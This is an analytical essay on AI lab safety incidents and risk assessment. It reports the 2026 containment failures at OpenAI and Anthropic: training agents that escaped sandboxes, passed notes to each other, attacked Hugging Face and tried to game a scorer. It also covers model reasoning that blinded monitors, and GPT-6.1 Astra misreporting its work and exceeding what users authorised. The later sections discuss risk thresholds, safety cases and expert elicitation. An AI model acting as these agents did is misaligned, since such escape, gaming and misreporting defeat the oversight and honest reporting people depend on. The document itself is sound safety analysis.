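The signs began on 8 May, when an agent in training received a task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on files the agent couldn't reach. To reach the internet, the agent tried to break into one of its few tools, a shared service that supplied software packages. It failed, but within days other agents were leaving notes for one another on the service, and by 26 May some had used it to get online. Around then, an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access. The technical report mentions no halt to the runs at that point. Continuing made sense only if the behaviour was peculiar to particular runs and further training wouldn't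 make it worse. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour, and that agents probed their surroundings more often as one of the relevant runs went on.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. They seem to have thought it was enough to know the cause of the scanning. Although attacks are expected in a hacking test, the package service wasn't a target in this one. Their advice also depended on the outer boundary holding, whatever happened inside it.

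Heavy traffic from the agents brought the service down late on 4 July. Responders investigated on 5 July and found the administrator-level compromise, by then nine days old. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and over two days closed the routes they knew about and removed a credential that many workloads had shared. These repairs were sensible, but they dealt only with particular holes, and the agents were still just as able and inclined to look for new ones. The leaders responsible for incident response also didn't know about the message board or grasp its importance, although responders had identified it on 27 June.

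On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. Cyber evaluations resumed the next day, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. Anyone who had been reassured by the failed attempts was applying the barrier rule on the evidence of only three tries.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, and the investigators give examples of agents that joined while recognising that it was outside their task.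 The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed for days. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and on 17 July OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alert, about the agents' activity inside its network, came on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. The next day, the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

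OpenAI's later analysis supports the link with persistence. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that had longer to work were also more likely to join the discussion. Giving up on an impossible task is harmless, but a model that has learned not to give up may look elsewhere for a solution.

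### Anthropic's missing barrier

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search for similar incidents, and it found four. In each, the outside partner that built the tests had mistakenly left them connected to the internet, so there was no barrier to defeat. Claude had been told in its prompts that it had no internet access.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on the configuration of the test environment as its only layer of defence. The company had not told the models which systems were off limits, had no process for checking that the environment was sealed, and had no monitor that could step in during the tests. A clean record does not show that an environment is sealed, because agents may not yet have used a connection that was left open.

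Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, it retracted that interpretation and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed. It had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public code library, behaved much the same when the evidence that the internet was real became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped its attack in the original incident when it realised its target was real, but it continued in most reruns, so its earlier decision to stop may have been luck.

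Closing the connection fixes a configuration error. But if the model is also reckless in pursuing its task, it will try to get past the next barrier too.

Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When the company built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took comparable actions about 30% of the time. They did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it's hard to know what they would have done on the real internet.

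People had also overruled some useful warnings, though these concerned training rather than the four incidents. Anthropic trains its models partly on automatically scored tasks, and some of those tasks were impossible or rewarded cheating. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for repair. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automatic flags as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

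Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved much less badly. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses a flag during training may therefore make a sandbox less safe months later.

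### Why layers have to fail independently

Both companies decided they needed several layers of protection. A second layer adds less protection if it fails for the same reasons as the first.

Suppose that two barriers each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that defeats both. That cause occurs 0.1% of the time, and each barrier also fails by itself 0.9% of the time. The chance that both fail is then:

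0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108, or about 1 in 925

| Number of barriers | All failures independent | A tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

Because the barriers share a cause of failure, a third barrier adds almost no protection. Keeping two barriers and halving the share of failures that come from the common cause, from a tenth to a twentieth, would help far more. It would lower the chance that both fail to about 1 in 1,700.

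In these incidents, shared causes weakened several protections at once. OpenAI's package service was a legitimate tool for agents, but it was also part of the barrier between them and the internet, and it let supposedly separate agents find each other. Agents that gained control of it therefore weakened all of these protections together. Both companies had also removed several layers of protection with a single decision to switch off safeguards for their cyber tests. They had a good reason, since the tests couldn't measure how well a model attacks if it refused to attack anything.

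Anthropic's check of whether its monitors would have caught the incidents revealed a less obvious shared cause of failure. Its new real-time monitors caught them reliably, but another set, which read the model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The model's own restraint and these monitors would have failed for the same reason. A monitor that saw only network traffic might have caught the case, because a connection to the real internet looks the same whether or not the model treats it as simulated.

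Even the 1% in this example is less reliable than it looks. A failure rate measured on models that stop at the first obstacle does little to predict the rate for models that search for a weakness, and an agent that can attack the monitoring as well as the sandbox may cause both to fail.

### Novelty or neglect?

One sympathetic explanation is that trust in containment was reasonable until agents changed. OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorisation, and attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The agents also used previously unknown flaws. The episode also surprised specialists. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the outside investigators, calls it a major warning shot.

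Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that security firms routinely test dangerous tools in sandboxes and are expected to make sure the sandboxes work. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said many in his field would see Anthropic's error as "sloppy" and that a mainstream security company might face lawsuits for similar mistakes.

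OpenAI's own report partly supports this view. It says that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and lists long-established principles that remain vital. One is least privilege, which means giving each program only the access it needs. A single credential shared by many workloads is hard to reconcile with that principle.

The dates help to separate the two explanations. Novelty explains the events of early May fairly well, since few people would have expected isolated agents to start leaving each other notes. It explains 27 June less well, because staff had seen forbidden internet access a month earlier, and it hardly explains the restart on 7 July. By then, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over a service it relied on for containment. It couldn't have patched an undiscovered flaw, but it could have kept the agents away from the service, as it did two weeks later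 by removing the service from that environment.

Some allowance for hindsight is fair. OpenAI concedes that early signals could have triggered a faster response, but its report doesn't give the number of similar alerts that had turned out to be harmless. Without that number, we can't tell how unusual the 27 June alert looked to the people on call. They may also have grown used to strange behaviour in hacking tests, which would be normalization of deviance, but the report contains too little about their thinking to establish this.

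Neglect explains more in Anthropic's case. An unintended internet connection is an ordinary error, and checking for one requires no theory of how agents behave. But the error now had worse consequences. A less capable model might have failed to use the connection, while these models worked for 10 to 34 hours per run and got into real systems. At both companies, familiar security weaknesses seem to have existed for some time before more persistent agents made them dangerous.

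### The argument for gradual release

OpenAI draws a more hopeful lesson from its long-running model. It argues that because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, a developer should start with limited, monitored use, pause when something goes wrong, and turn each failure into a new test. This worked in OpenAI's case. While only a small number of its own staff had access, the company found failures that its evaluations had missed. Testing for longer with the old evaluations would probably not have revealed them.

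The argument depends on three assumptions: that limited access limits the damage, that monitoring catches trouble quickly, and that people can reverse the effects. None of these held up well with the Hugging Face agents. Only a few staff used the research model, but restricting the number of users does little to restrict what each agent can reach. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work more than on research tests like this one. The company says its expanded monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This result is encouraging, but it comes from rerunning a known incident, and the people who improved the monitors already knew what to look for.

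A developer also can't always undo what an agent has done. OpenAI quickly closed the contest entry that its model had posted on GitHub, but other entrants had already read it, and six later record submissions cite it. The leak was a useful idea about training, but a password or a malicious program would have spread just as easily.

Gradual release is therefore a good way to discover unfamiliar faults, but only if containment at the first stage can already withstand the worst thing the agent might do.

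### What should have to be true before work resumes?

After the long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards and tested them by replaying a small set of the situations where the model had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and in July it reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

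The main objection is that OpenAI didn't say what result would have been good enough. It didn't publish a required detection rate, a definition of low severity or the number of replays. If it had replayed 20 situations and missed nothing serious, the true rate of serious misses could still have been as high as 14%. OpenAI notes that replays also understate the problem when the model happens not to repeat its bad behaviour.

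The "low-severity" label is also questionable. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran. The case is minor if judged by its outcome, but in Dillon and Tinsley's terms it was a near miss.

Before it runs the replay, a company can write down which behaviours would rule out a restart and who has the final say. Otherwise, staff who want their model back will decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results. OpenAI might reply that nobody can set a sensible number in advance for a kind of failure nobody has seen before. That is partly true, but a company can still settle these two questions without a number.

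The rules for stopping have since become clearer than the rules for starting again. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a new procedure that requires staff to pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On 27 June, training continued unless someone found a reason to stop it. The new procedure's weak point is that staff must judge whether an alert is false, and Anthropic's reviewers also thought the flags they dismissed were false. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the safety framework OpenAI was rewriting dated from 2023, when many of these dangers were still theoretical.

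OpenAI wrote in August that it had reviewed its research workloads one at a time to decide whether each could safely resume. Anthropic was more specific about its tests of hacking ability. Outside partners now have to keep the sandbox offline by default, check its configuration before every evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, state what is off limits, and monitor each run live. The model also has to try to escape under supervision before the real test begins. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. These precautions don't measure how safe the tests are, but an outsider could at least check whether a company had followed them.

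OpenAI soon faced the question again in September, when one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and the company stopped training its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This is a weak standard because it relies on the company's own confidence, and Kahneman and Klein's work gives little reason to treat confidence as evidence.

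OpenAI then did better than its stated condition. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes moving this work into offline environments and using the company's strongest models to attack the boundaries. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that these agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet through flaws that the company then fixed. Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This finding is much stronger evidence than a clean record because the agents were trying hard to get out. But it doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to find, and persistent agents are good at finding those.

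Outsiders have confirmed little of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues also did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned repairs.

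METR wants independent researchers in future investigations to also examine whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address the causes of an incident, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic has given METR wide access to review its four incidents, initially for eight weeks from September. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents, and the inquiry's findings had apparently not yet appeared.

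## Does formal risk assessment do better?

A company that restarts a model when it feels confident has nothing to check that feeling against. Formal risk assessment should give it a documented procedure and a limit written down in advance. Engineers have relied on such procedures for decades in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry. AI companies have adopted parts of them, but AI systems change much faster than aircraft or reactors.

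### How the procedure works

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, set out five stages, based on international standards:

1. In planning, the company decides which system and which uses the assessment covers, and how much risk it will accept.
2. In identification, staff list the ways harm could come about. One established technique is to go through a process with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". Applied to an AI agent, "more" might lead someone to ask what happens if it runs all night instead of for an hour.
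3. In analysis, staff estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm in each scenario.
4. In evaluation, they compare the result with the limit from the planning stage.
5. In mitigation, they add safeguards if the risk is above the limit, then estimate again. The risk that remains is called residual risk.

Other industries often set a numerical limit on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from aviation and nuclear power. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, a common rule is to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

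A careful assessor also leaves a safety margin, a gap between the estimate and the limit to allow for error. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI companies calls for a margin that covers the chance that a model improves after the assessment, that testers failed to bring out its full ability, or that people find ways around the safeguards. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies often leave the margin out.

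### An invented estimate

Suppose a company wants to release a model that could help criminals attack hospital computers. Its staff expect 10 serious attempts a year with the model's help. They think that 1% of attempts will succeed and that 10% of the successes will do severe harm:

10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 severe events a year

That is one severe event a century. If the company's limit is 0.05 a year, or one event in 20 years, the model passes.

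But the staff have guessed all three inputs, and an honest assessor would give ranges:

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Share of successes that are severe | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Severe events a year | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 10 |

The result now runs from one event in 100,000 years to nearly one a month, a factor of a million.

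The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. Suppose that each varies independently and is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, so that 1 to 10 attempts is as likely as 10 to 100. Then 90% of the results lie between about 0.0002 and 0.46 events a year, and there is about a one in four chance that the true rate is above the limit. The average result is about 0.1, ten times the central estimate and twice the limit, because a few very high results raise it. Staff with the same beliefs could therefore report a pass or a fail, depending on whether the procedure uses the central estimate or the average.

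A safety margin would help here. If the company requires the central estimate to be below a tenth of the limit, the threshold is 0.005 and the model fails. The company then needs a safeguard that at least halves the risk.

The estimate is useful even though it is so uncertain. Colleagues who disagree about the release can use it to find out which input they disagree about. The company can also see how much further research would narrow the range. For example, narrowing the number of attempts to between 5 and 20 would shrink the overall range from a factor of a million to a factor of 40,000. The company can also see how a new capability might affect the total, since doubling all three inputs makes severe events eight times as frequent. But multiplying the inputs doesn't reduce the uncertainty about each one, such as how many criminals will try.

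### From an estimate to a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its author starts with a claim such as "our programmers can safely use this agent for the next three months", breaks it into narrower claims that would together establish it, and attaches evidence to each. Any of the five rules of thumb can appear among the narrower claims, but an author who writes "the sandbox will hold" has to explain why, and a critic can challenge the explanation.

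*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats numerical estimates and safety cases as complementary, because a safety case explains why the estimated probabilities justify a decision. Some AI developers already write arguments of this kind for particular risks. Some researchers want them to argue that the chance of any catastrophe stays below a limit for as long as the system is in use.

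People who write a safety case usually know which conclusion their employer wants. In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. They had in effect applied the clean-record rule, which the safety case should have replaced.

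Ziosi and colleagues have a more basic doubt about using safety cases for AI. Engineers developed them for mature technologies, and they become less valuable when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case can't rule out a hazard that nobody thought of, so it may create a false sense of safety. A rule of thumb has the same limit, but people are more likely to mistake a long document with evidence attached to every claim for a complete analysis. Asking a separate team to write the best case against release would help guard against this and take fairly little effort.

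### How accurate are experts, simple rules and models?

Nobody seems to have compared informal judgement with formal assessment across a large number of AI releases. The evidence comes from other fields, and some of it applies to AI much better than the rest.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula or another fixed procedure. On average, the fixed procedures were about 10% more accurate. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The gap remained even for more experienced experts. Experts also did relatively worse when the information included an interview, which is a reason for concern about judging an AI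 model mainly by chatting with it.

These findings carry over best to common faults. A company that records thousands of customer complaints could test whether a fixed formula, combining test scores with testers' verdicts, predicts complaints better than a manager does. For catastrophes, there are no past cases from which to build a formula. The psychologist Paul Meehl described another limit, which matters more as systems change. A formula may predict well how often a man goes to the cinema, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. A tester who knows that a new model can send email for the first time may likewise have reason to set a formula aside. But people tend to see exceptions far too often, which is partly why the formulas predicted better than they did.

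Gigerenzer and Brighton's comparison of regression with simple rules bears on how complex a written procedure should be. Regression was right about 77% of the time on the cases used to fit it and 68% on new ones, while the take-the-best rule scored 75% and 71%. The simple rule's three-point lead on new cases is small, but it supports using a short risk model instead of a long one when data are scarce.

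Some of the 22 experts at the workshop Jackson and colleagues organised reached a similar conclusion about AI. They doubted that the available evidence justified very detailed risk models. When data are poor, a detailed model can look accurate even though its results depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. A simpler model may be more stable.

Formal methods can also give different answers to different users. In the European project ASSURANCE, which ended in 2001, seven expert teams assessed the same ammonia storage plant. Their estimates of how often particular accidents would happen differed by several orders of magnitude. An earlier European exercise had also found wide differences. Chemical engineers understand how ammonia spreads and have records of how often valves and pipes fail. AI assessors have much less knowledge and data of this kind, so there is little reason to expect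 them to agree more closely. A company with only one team's estimate would not see this disagreement, but it could check for it by paying for a second, independent estimate.

Many organisations avoid exact numbers by using a risk matrix, a grid in which staff rate likelihood and severity as, say, low, medium or high and read off a priority. Louis Anthony Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Suppose "medium" likelihood means 1% to 10%, "high" likelihood means anything above that, and "medium" severity means a loss of $1 million to $10 million. A 9% chance of losing $9 million is rated medium on both. An 11% chance of losing $1.1 million is rated higher, although its expected loss is only about a seventh as large.

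Cox's result is mathematical, so it applies to AI without adjustment. He also found that a risk matrix can lead to worse decisions than chance when more severe hazards are less likely. People expect roughly this pattern from AI, with many small harms and a few possible catastrophes. The European Code of Practice accepts risk matrices and verbal scores such as "moderate" or "critical". Ratings like Anthropic's "very low" and "low" have a related weakness, because one label can cover a wide range of probabilities.

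### Where judgement comes back in

A formal assessment still requires judgement, starting with which scenarios staff choose to include. In the hospital example, the company estimated 0.01 severe events a year from one kind of attack. If it overlooked ten other equally likely routes to harm, the true total is 0.11, more than twice the limit. Jackson and colleagues therefore think many current estimates are in effect lower bounds. A lower bound can still help a company choose between safeguards, but it can't show that a system's risk is below a safety limit.

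Assessors must also decide which inputs depend on each other. Suppose an attack has three steps and a model has a 10% chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, the model completes all three 0.1% of the time. If one underlying skill determines success at every step, it completes all three 10% of the time, a hundred times as often. Most current risk models assume independence, although AI abilities tend to improve together. Dependence between steps matters especially after a capability jump, when a model may get better at every step at once. Modelling it is laborious, because 5 inputs form 10 pairs and 10 inputs form 45.

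Experts often supply the numbers in a formal risk assessment because tests don't measure them. A benchmark can show that a model is able to write malicious software, but not how many people will ask for it or how quickly their targets will defend themselves. In mature fields, assessors can compare their predictions with events, as insurers do with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI assessors worry about haven't happened. AI assessors can still check some inputs separately, for instance by running an uplift trial to see whether a model helps novice hackers as much as they assumed.

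AI companies usually set capability thresholds instead of estimating harm directly. Koessler and colleagues propose that a company or regulator first set a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, and then use it to work out the capability threshold. In the hospital example, with 10 attempts a year and 10% of successes severe, the model reaches the limit of 0.05 severe successes a year when 5% of attempts succeed. The company could then test for a success rate of 5%, or 0.5% with a tenfold safety margin. If there are actually 100 attempts a year, the 5% threshold is ten times too high, and testing the model would not reveal the error.

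Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds make it harder for people to decide what is acceptable after seeing the result, and help a company spend its safety budget consistently. They also acknowledge that estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, and that a firm limit gives people a reason to produce low ones. An employee who wants a model to pass could change a guess of 1% to 0.3%, and nobody could show that this was wrong. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, and that for now companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds. This seems a reasonable compromise, but it leaves the final decision to someone weighing several considerations.

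Choosing a baseline also takes judgement. Many developers estimate marginal risk, the extra risk compared with an alternative such as an earlier model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed. Comparing each model with the last causes the same drift, but it can spread across a whole industry when companies compare themselves with one another. Companies also seldom explain how they combine separate risks into one verdict, or whether a single unacceptable risk is enough to stop a release.

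### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

Aviation regulators set the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures, whereas AI developers usually choose the limit, the method and the evidence themselves. Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies and organisations focused on AI safety have taken over a decision that belongs to democratic institutions. They write mainly about military uses, but the objection applies more widely.

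Khlaaf and Myers West appeal to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk, and that elected representatives and regulators then decide whether the public should accept it. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he took to be the risk people normally accept in everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse AI developers of borrowing terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" and weakening their meaning, so that a company appears to meet a standard it hasn't met.

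Their point about legitimacy is persuasive, and Koessler and colleagues also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds. It is less clear what a public limit would achieve now. A legislature could adopt aviation's one-in-a-billion limit, but nobody could show that a general-purpose AI model met it. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably reply that a system shouldn't be used in a weapon or a power station if nobody can show it is safe. That is a good answer for such uses, where it is fairly clear what would be lost by refusing, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use for very different things.

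### The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task a user had authorised without checking with the user.

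Alongside these faults, the model was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its permissions. She said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its permissions and on how it reported its work.

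This model could easily have passed several rules of thumb. Its name suggested a small update to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. A tester with a job to finish might have preferred it to the old model because it gave up less often. A developer who relied on the agent's own summary could have missed the faults, since one of them was misreporting its work. Planned tests can compare what an agent did with what it says it did across many tasks, which few people would do by hand.

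The case also contrasts with the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released based on good scores despite its testers' unease. After that failure, the company promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, and in September 2026 it blocked one for that reason.

But this was a success for planned testing, not for formal risk assessment as a whole. The press reports include no estimate of likelihood or severity, and no scores or pass mark. "Didn't quite meet the bar" may refer to a number OpenAI had fixed in advance or to a judgement Jain's team made after seeing the results. Only days earlier, OpenAI had halted much of the work on its most capable models after another model got around its network restrictions, and public scrutiny was intense. The same test results might not have stopped a release at a time of less scrutiny. Because the model never reached the public, nobody can be sure that it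 would have done harm.

The baseline, the predecessor model GPT-6 Astra, was also questionable. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. A new model could therefore match GPT-6 Astra and still be worse than those two models.

After shelving the release, OpenAI planned to find out why the model's behaviour had got worse and to keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Ziosi and colleagues point out that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases, and a model that exceeds its authority can do damage inside a company too.

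OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, only seven weeks after shelving 6.1, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) lists its risk levels as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It is OpenAI's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. The company expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. These levels describe what the model can do, so they don't show whether it stays within its permissions better than 6.1 did.

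The journalist Jasper Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be making it. The episode supports him to some extent, because if the tests found a real danger, the public's protection depended on OpenAI choosing to act on the results.

### Methods in between

A company that can't produce a trustworthy estimate can use one of several methods that combine some of the speed of a rule of thumb with some of the discipline of a formal procedure, instead of going back to impressions.

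Structured expert elicitation is a planned way of collecting and combining expert judgements. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague, and exchanging reasons shows when experts have understood a question differently.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average was 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval describes uncertainty about the experts' average opinion, which could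 be much narrower than the uncertainty about the risk itself. Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

The experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if companies and governments took practical precautions. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be more than 70% (1 − 0.95²⁴). Some of the experts may believe that. But the risks overlap, which lowers the total, and people who consider 24 dangers one at a time may not notice what their answers imply together. A good elicitation would show them the total and let them revise their answers.

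The method would still have improved on Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6, in which the lowest option covered everything below 50%. Asking each person privately for a probability and a reason takes little longer. Some organisers also test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. For AI, they could use questions that will be settled within months, such as whether the next model will pass a certain test. Good scores on these wouldn't guarantee good judgement about catastrophes, because reliable intuition needs feedback and experts get none about catastrophes.

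Few experts know both AI and a field such as biological weapons, so some researchers have tried using language models to simulate experts. Jackson and colleagues see promise in this but warn that it is circular, because the assessor would be asking an AI system how dangerous systems like it are. A more capable model might also have learned to recognise the question.

Rules with written premises and expiry conditions take much less work. Staff keep the rule of thumb but write down why they believe it and what would end it. For example:

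- An agent may change code on the company's test servers without review.
- The reason is that the servers have no known route to the internet, and monitors recorded no attempt to find one in 3,000 runs.
- The permission ends if the model, its tools or the network changes, if a monitor records an attempt, or after three months, whichever comes first.

This still combines a clean-record rule with a barrier rule, but a newcomer who inherits it also learns the conditions, which people may otherwise lose when they pass a rule on.

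Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe supported much the same practice for formal risk models. They wanted a record of the evidence behind each assumption, and generally agreed that substantial new evidence should prompt an update. Examples include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or a surprising test result. Fixed review dates alone work badly when change is fast. If a company updates its AI model every six weeks and reviews its rules every six months, about four updates go by between reviews. Scheduled reviews are still worth keeping as a backstop in case nobody notices the new evidence.

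Nobody can write an expiry condition for a premise they don't know they are relying on. Before 2026, few people would have listed "separate agents can't leave each other notes" among their premises. Even when a condition exists, people can dismiss it by calling an update minor. This is harder to do when software can check the condition, as it can for a new version number or an added permission.

Setting a limit in advance counters the temptation to reinterpret results. Before anyone sees a score, the company records what it will measure, what result would stop the release, and who can make an exception. The measure should be simple enough for another team to repeat.

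Some restrictions can reduce risk without an estimate of the danger. Suppose the company in the hospital example first releases its model to 1% of users. If attempts fall in proportion, the highest estimate drops from 10 severe events a year to 0.1, and the company doesn't have to know which estimate is right. But 0.1 is still above its limit of 0.05, and criminals may try harder than other people to get early access, so the company would probably also want to vet the first users.

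The table compares these methods. The accuracy column relies mostly on evidence from other fields.

| Method | Speed | Transparency | Accuracy | Response to novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | Minutes to days | Low, because the premise is usually unstated | Good where signs are valid and feedback is quick, otherwise doubtful | Poor, because a familiar sign may no longer mean the same thing |
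| Formal estimate or safety case | Weeks to months | High if the company publishes its inputs and reasoning | Unproven for rare AI harms; expert teams can differ by orders of magnitude | Fair if staff think of the new scenario and redo the work, otherwise poor |
| Structured expert elicitation | Days to months | Fairly high, because it records reasons and disagreements | More consistent than casual opinion, but unproven for rare AI harms | Fair, because experts can reason about unfamiliar cases but can't check their answers |
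| Rule with written premises and expiry conditions | Minutes to apply, hours to write | High | About the same as the underlying rule while its premises hold | Good for changes that somebody listed, poor for others |
| Limit fixed in advance | Quick to apply, slower to set | High if published | Depends on the measure, but hard to bend after the results arrive | Good if it caps the possible damage, poor if it relies on an outdated test |
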